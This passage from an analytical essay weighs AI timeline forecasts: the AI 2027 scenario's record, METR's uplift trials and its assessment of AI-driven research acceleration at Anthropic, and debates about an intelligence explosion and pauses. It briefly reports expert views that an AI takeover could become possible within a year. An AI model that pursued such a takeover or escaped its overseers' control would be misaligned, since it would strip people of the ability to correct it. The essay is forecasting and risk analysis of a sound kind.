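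By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. But AI Futures Project had also dropped its older predictions from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. This removed the SWE-bench miss, so some of the apparent improvement probably came from dropping those predictions.

The scenario's clearest miss for mid-2026 was its prediction that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together and make computing power a high priority. The group thinks it would have heard by August if this had happened. The scenario did better on the gap between Chinese and American models, which it put at about six months. One version of the August post gives the real gap as seven months and another gives four. The scenario also said that by mid-2026 OpenBrain would be secure against major criminal hacking groups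 and disgruntled employees, a standard the group doubted Anthropic or OpenAI had met.

The scenario predicts that its leading company will have annualized revenue of $55 billion at the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualized revenue in July, so at least one of them had reached $50 billion with five months left in the year. A central path from the original model also has AI reaching an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's result in May was just over three hours, so the horizon would have to double more than five times in the rest of the year.

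Leopold Aschenbrenner, who like Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in an earlier forecast, his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Three of its main predictions are on course, one has failed, and it is too early to judge the others. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year, and the measured rate is 10.7-fold, though he was extending an existing trend. Investment in AI has exceeded his projections, and AI does well on tests of the office work that graduates do. In spring 2026, AI revenue still looked well short of the roughly $100 billion he had sketched, but the two companies passed that figure a few months later. He was clearly wrong to expect freely downloadable models to fall far behind, since the best ones, from China, are only months behind the leading American systems. This error barely affects his dates, but it weakens his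 argument that the United States could secure a lasting lead by guarding its algorithms and models. AGI in 2027 is still an open question, as is his prediction that the American government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

### Whether AI tools speed programmers up

The scenario's takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research. Progress on this measure, the most important one for the scenario, was well behind what the scenario predicted, which the 65% average pace obscures. In February the group estimated that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level.

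METR's randomised trial in 2025 gave good grounds for a lower starting level. Open-source developers worked on tasks with and without early-2025 AI tools. METR decided at random when they could use the tools, because developers left to choose might use AI mainly for the tasks it suits, making the tools look better than they are. The tasks took longer when developers could use AI. If AI was slowing some skilled programmers down, it probably wasn't speeding up AI research much.

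The trial also raised doubts about other evidence on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. Most of that evidence is people's own impressions. A reader of the February grading pointed out that METR's trial was perhaps the only study to measure actual working time, and had shown such impressions to be unreliable. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median respondent said AI doubled their coding speed. Even if that is accurate, research as a whole speeds up by less, because coding is only part of the work and researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

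A later METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low, because the people who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study in which they would sometimes have to work without it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP and worked at METR at the time, said it had become very hard to measure the speedup because nobody wanted to give up AI.

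The first trial is therefore good evidence about the tools of early 2025 but weak evidence about those of late 2026. Low uplift in early 2025 also doesn't imply slow growth since. If uplift was near 1 then and is 2 now, it has risen faster than if it had started at 1.5.

### The moving dates

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
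|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecast moved later in 2025 by more than the table shows, because an Automated Coder is easier to build than a superhuman coder and should arrive first. Much of the delay came from correcting the model's overestimate of how much AI would help with research, so that part reflected a mistake by the forecasters, not a slowdown in AI.

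AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the move in the other direction. New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If each doubling takes four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer. The lower requirement may be right, but it rests on his impression of one model, and nobody knows the true threshold. In November the group moved its forecast again, under a title that put the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all".

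Some readers took the first change as a failure. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reprinted from the Guardian, Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline". Several newspapers compared his old most likely year with newer medians. The AI Futures Project complained that they also attributed to him the forecast on its website, which used Lifland's numbers. Others admired the willingness to revise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, had already praised the exchange with titotal as the right way to work, in which people publish a wrong answer, listen to the criticism and make the model less wrong.

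Mowshowitz's view is closer to the truth, since forecasters should change their dates when they learn of an error, and the scenario's own date for a superhuman coder is still three months away. But the size of the changes is a reason to doubt the forecasts' precision. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after late 2029. By August he put that chance at little more than 10%, and his 80% range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030. A forecast that can change this much in eight months should probably have a wider range. Lifland's range, from June 2027 to October 2070, allows for much more uncertainty.

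### The uplift model

By August 2026 the group preferred to forecast from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because it had a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of what time horizon one would need. The simple version of the model in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast.

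An uplift of 1 means no help at all, which is why the model doubles only the part above 1. From a starting value of 2, uplift reaches 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty. It passes 20 in the following month. The general formula is:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

With Kokotajlo's figures this is 5 × log₂(19/1), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

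| Current uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The last row uses the target from the group's full model, which moves the date by less than four months. The date is much more sensitive to the other two inputs. If the top of METR's measured range is right, the wait is a year longer than Kokotajlo's. His figure of 2 is a compromise between METR's results, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4.

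The doubling time also depends on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey coincided with an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. He argues that staff who overrate AI by a constant amount would not distort the trend. That is correct if the surveys are comparable, but the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey, so some of the growth could come from the change in method and respondents.

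Kokotajlo was encouraged that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method without knowing the others' views. The group admits it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what it already believed, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift figures. The three methods also share assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow, so an error there would move all three forecasts together.

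Current uplift is the easiest of the three inputs to estimate more accurately, because an AI company can measure how much faster AI makes its own staff work. The forecast shifts by a year depending on whether uplift is 1.2 or 2, and surveys of people's impressions aren't reliable enough to show which is right.

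## The measured speed-up at Anthropic and the forecasts of November 2026

For its August forecasts, the AI Futures Project estimated how much AI was helping AI researchers largely from surveys of their impressions. That same month, Anthropic let staff from METR, the research group that measures AI's time horizons, study the question using the company's internal data. METR published its findings on 5 November, judging that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. Within days, prominent forecasters had shortened their timelines.

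### Eleven weeks inside the company

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI, including data on models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

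The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier period.

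Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The choice of method adds a lot of uncertainty that the confidence interval leaves out, and the lowest figure, 1.1, would mean almost no change.

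The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when the Mythos model arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. But dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. If that is right, part of the 1.9 speed-up was a one-time gain from a new family of models, which forecasters shouldn't expect to recur every year.

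The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw everything were left with considerable doubt.

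The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish operations, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the missing material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic has all the data, so its agreement is some evidence, although a company that has just gone public may also gain from a reputation for rapid progress. Its earlier behaviour doesn't fit that suspicion very well. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97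 from one of the indicators in the private version.

METR also examined that August report in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

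METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, and guessed that AI now accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80%.

A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old pace. Eighty per cent of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7. If AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them, the answer is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, which also rounds to 1.7. Different inputs matter much more:

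| Total pace | AI's effect if it caused 80% | AI's effect if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. His forecast was about right if the lower figures in the table are correct, but it missed most of the acceleration if the central estimate is correct.

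The share of the speed-up that comes from AI matters as much as the total, because a speed-up from another cause wouldn't feed back into itself. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for choosing 80%.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has seen only the public version. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two.

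Part of AI progress comes from bigger training runs, which AI researchers don't speed up. By Epoch AI's measurements, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and bigger training runs supply a factor of 3.6. If progress were 1.7 times as fast, effective compute would grow 56-fold a year. Training runs would still supply a factor of 3.6, so algorithms would have to supply a factor of 16, which used to take about two and a half years. Cotra allowed for algorithms improving two to three times as fast as before.

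Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so making them faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Cotra assumed that thinking and experiments matter equally, which means AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as fast for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. She raised her estimate to roughly ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

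Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about twelve times as fast. This matches Cotra's figure, but the match is not very strong evidence, because she thinks the true number could be much higher or lower, and METR's earlier trial showed that programmers can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. Her result also depends on the equal weights. If thinking counts for only a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, researchers would have to be 8 to 27 times as fast.

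Even the lower end of her range would be a big change from the spring. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up of the company's workers very unlikely, and its author would have radically shortened their timelines if it had been true.

### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra concluded that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the pace of progress keeps rising as AI improves.

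A simple example shows how much depends on that condition. Over the past year, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at its old pace, and its pace doubled. Suppose first that the pace now stays at double. Then suppose instead that it doubles again after every further two years' worth of progress:

| Progress still to come, in years at the old pace | Time needed at a steady double pace | Time needed if the pace keeps doubling |
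|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 18 months |
| 6 | 36 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 60 months | 23 months |

If the pace keeps doubling, any amount of progress would happen within two years. Cotra's extrapolation is even faster, but it relies on the same kind of feedback. METR's figure of 1.9 can't confirm that feedback, because it is an average over about a year and doesn't show whether the pace was still rising at the end.

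The feedback loop would still fail if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's usefulness to researchers, and one year of faster progress is weak evidence that this won't happen.

### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR's report. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company would choose such an AI over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

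In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder, which should come before a Superhuman AI Researcher, had been January 2030. He moved his forecast by more than two years in less than three months.

The group used several methods:

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 | February 2027 |
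| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help to researchers per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Research taste here means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. Unlike Cotra's extrapolation, most of these methods don't depend on the acceleration compounding. The straight-line method assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, and it still gives 2027. But an intelligence explosion would begin with a Superhuman AI Researcher, so a forecast of what happens after that point has to assume some feedback.

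The February date deserves the least weight. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive set of model runs gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. A forecast that keeps only the runs matching METR's figure therefore relies on a small and unusually fast minority. When the group also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. The group doesn't yet know why its model was wrong and calls its analysis of the error highly preliminary.

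A result that surprising could also mean that the measurement is wrong. Suppose a reader starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is real. Suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it weren't. The report then raises the reader's 4% to only 25%. If METR would wrongly report a doubling just 2% of the time, the chance rises to a little over 60%. The group's confidence therefore requires either a great deal of trust in METR or good evidence from elsewhere. The group did use other evidence, though METR's report influenced it most.

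Mowshowitz thinks the reader in this example should not have started at 4%. Six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic had estimated in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model that the speed-up was at least 1.5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been warning that their research was accelerating. A reader who had already raised the 4% to 20% would end up at 67%, even with the higher rate of false alarms. Mowshowitz is right that much of the November revision was overdue, although the companies' statements were harder to trust before an outside group had seen the data.

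### A weakness in judgment

On 20 November, METR published new tests of public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's time-horizon measurements, which had earlier shown AI's time horizon doubling about every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new results continue the exponential trend for some abilities, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

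In one test, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can automatically reward a model in training for correct code or proofs. Rewarding it for choosing a research direction is much harder, because they may need months to find out whether the choice was good.

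METR's result is some evidence against the February 2027 forecast. In the typical run behind that forecast, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. A median researcher at an AI company would probably produce at least one useful evaluation if asked for several. But METR tested public models, and Anthropic has stronger ones. The November report is consistent with both views. It found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

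Sayash Kapoor, one of the two Princeton authors who see AI as a normal technology, wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the harder tests. If AI matches a good researcher on these tests during 2027, the strongest objection to forecasts of short timelines will be gone. Continued failure would support the view that AI will speed up research without taking it over.

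### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

The most specific alternative to METR's explanation comes from Nostalgebraist, a blogger who had earlier criticised the biological anchors forecast. In November 2026, he pointed out in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores had also started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Nobody credits AI agents with that speed-up, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. The rate of improvement has therefore doubled once at each company, about a year apart, and Anthropic's speed-up may be the same improvement in training arriving late.

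This explanation fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, since OpenAI's earlier speed-up would already have raised METR's baseline. It also fits METR's view that something besides AI helped in late 2025. However, METR's 80% refers to the acceleration in October 2026, and its staff saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't. A one-time improvement in training would leave Anthropic's scores rising in a straight line at about the present slope, or falling back, while compounding feedback from AI should make the line steepen again.

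Tom Davidson, who built the compute-based model of takeoff speed, accepts that AI caused much of the speed-up but draws a narrower conclusion than Lifland's group. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, found strong evidence that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He divided the feedback loop into three steps:

1. More capable AI provides more research labour. This now looks much stronger than he had thought.
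2. More labour produces more effective research, even with the same number of chips. This looks somewhat stronger.
3. More effective research produces more capable AI. This looks slightly stronger.

His doubt is mostly about the second step. Researchers at Anthropic have already become much faster without a matching increase in computing power. If the need for experiments meant that extra thinking could at most double the pace of research, Cotra's estimate for algorithms would be impossible. But Davidson had also calculated a limit of six times the old pace for a milder bottleneck, and that is still compatible with everything METR found. Progress could then speed up a few times more and level off.

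Davidson adds that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion, and he doesn't think society could cope with that either.

### Christiano, Mowshowitz and Williams

Paul Christiano spent years defending gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky, but by November he was among the most alarmed. He gave three days of public talks and an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and wants companies to pause until security and alignment are much better. This is consistent with his warning of a high risk within three years, since a takeover can be possible within a year but likely only over a longer period. Patel has also changed his forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

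Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, but he worries that others now expect it. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens that year. This rule is hard to follow because a company has a limited number of researchers to divide between quick fixes and long projects.

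The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) is more sceptical. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, he considers three predictions: that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up dramatically, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically soon after that. Each prediction covers both the direction of change and its speed and scale. Williams doubts the speed and scale, partly because extraordinary events are rare and need extraordinary evidence, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments don't weaken the case for the direction. He counts Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan among other responsible sceptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly.

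Williams reasonably starts with a low probability for an intelligence explosion because such events are rare, but rarity is a poor reason to keep that probability low after several measurements have moved in the predicted direction. Relying too heavily on rarity may also have led superforecasters to miss the Olympiad gold medal, a case Williams himself cites.

Williams concludes that sceptics must admit they may be wrong, because none of their arguments is decisive, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

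### What a 20% chance already justifies

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil compared their forecasts in a conversation that Patel published. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%, but they agreed on much of what people should do about it.

People with such different forecasts can still agree on many precautions. Suppose a precaution is useful only if an intelligence explosion comes before 2029. Someone who gives that a 50% chance should take the precaution if its benefit in that case is more than twice its cost. At 20%, the benefit has to be more than five times the cost. The two forecasters would disagree only about measures whose benefit falls between two and five times the cost. Homeowners insure against fires that are far less likely than 20%. When the possible loss is control over the future, many inexpensive precautions easily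 meet both thresholds.

Measures with large downsides may not be worthwhile. Lifland and his colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher and that China could probably steal the method for training one. A pause of several years would delay new medicines and other benefits. It might also fail, or hand the lead to a developer who ignored it. If a pause has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the disaster, the good done by preventing it must be at least 50 times the harm done by the pause at Erdil's probability of 20%, and at least 20 times at 50%. Better evidence on whether a pause would work would matter more to this decision than a smaller gap between the forecasters' probabilities.

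Acting on a wrong date can also do harm. Suppose governments agree to halt AI development for 2027, but the dangerous systems would not have arrived until 2032. Researchers would spend the year studying models from which they might learn little about the later ones, and voters who had accepted an unnecessary halt might refuse a second. A safety team that expected humans to lose control within a year might drop a three-year project that it would have had time to finish. But if the intelligence explosion does come in 2027, a government that waited for Lifland and Erdil to agree would have no time left to act.

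Some measures are useful whether takeoff comes in 2027 or 2035. Better security protects a company's models in either case. Letting a trusted public body read the redacted evidence would disrupt little compared with a pause, and could show whether METR's 80% figure is well founded. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for this reason. The company's concern about helping competitors is real, but it is a stronger reason not to publish the evidence than to withhold it from a few people who would read it in confidence.

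On 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Six weeks is 42 days, so on that estimate each day of extra time requires at least fourteen days of delay. A gap that large is plausible, because a pause in one training run doesn't stop researchers from improving algorithms for the next. There is still reason for some caution about the figure, since the group's main model had just failed to predict the acceleration. The delay may also have benefits beyond the extra days if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal or to find faults in how it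 trains them.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The delay could matter more in a fast takeoff. If a new model arrives every 60 days, the wait slows the feedback loop by about a fifth. If AI shortened the cycle to ten days, the same wait would slow the loop by more than half, though only at companies that followed the rule.
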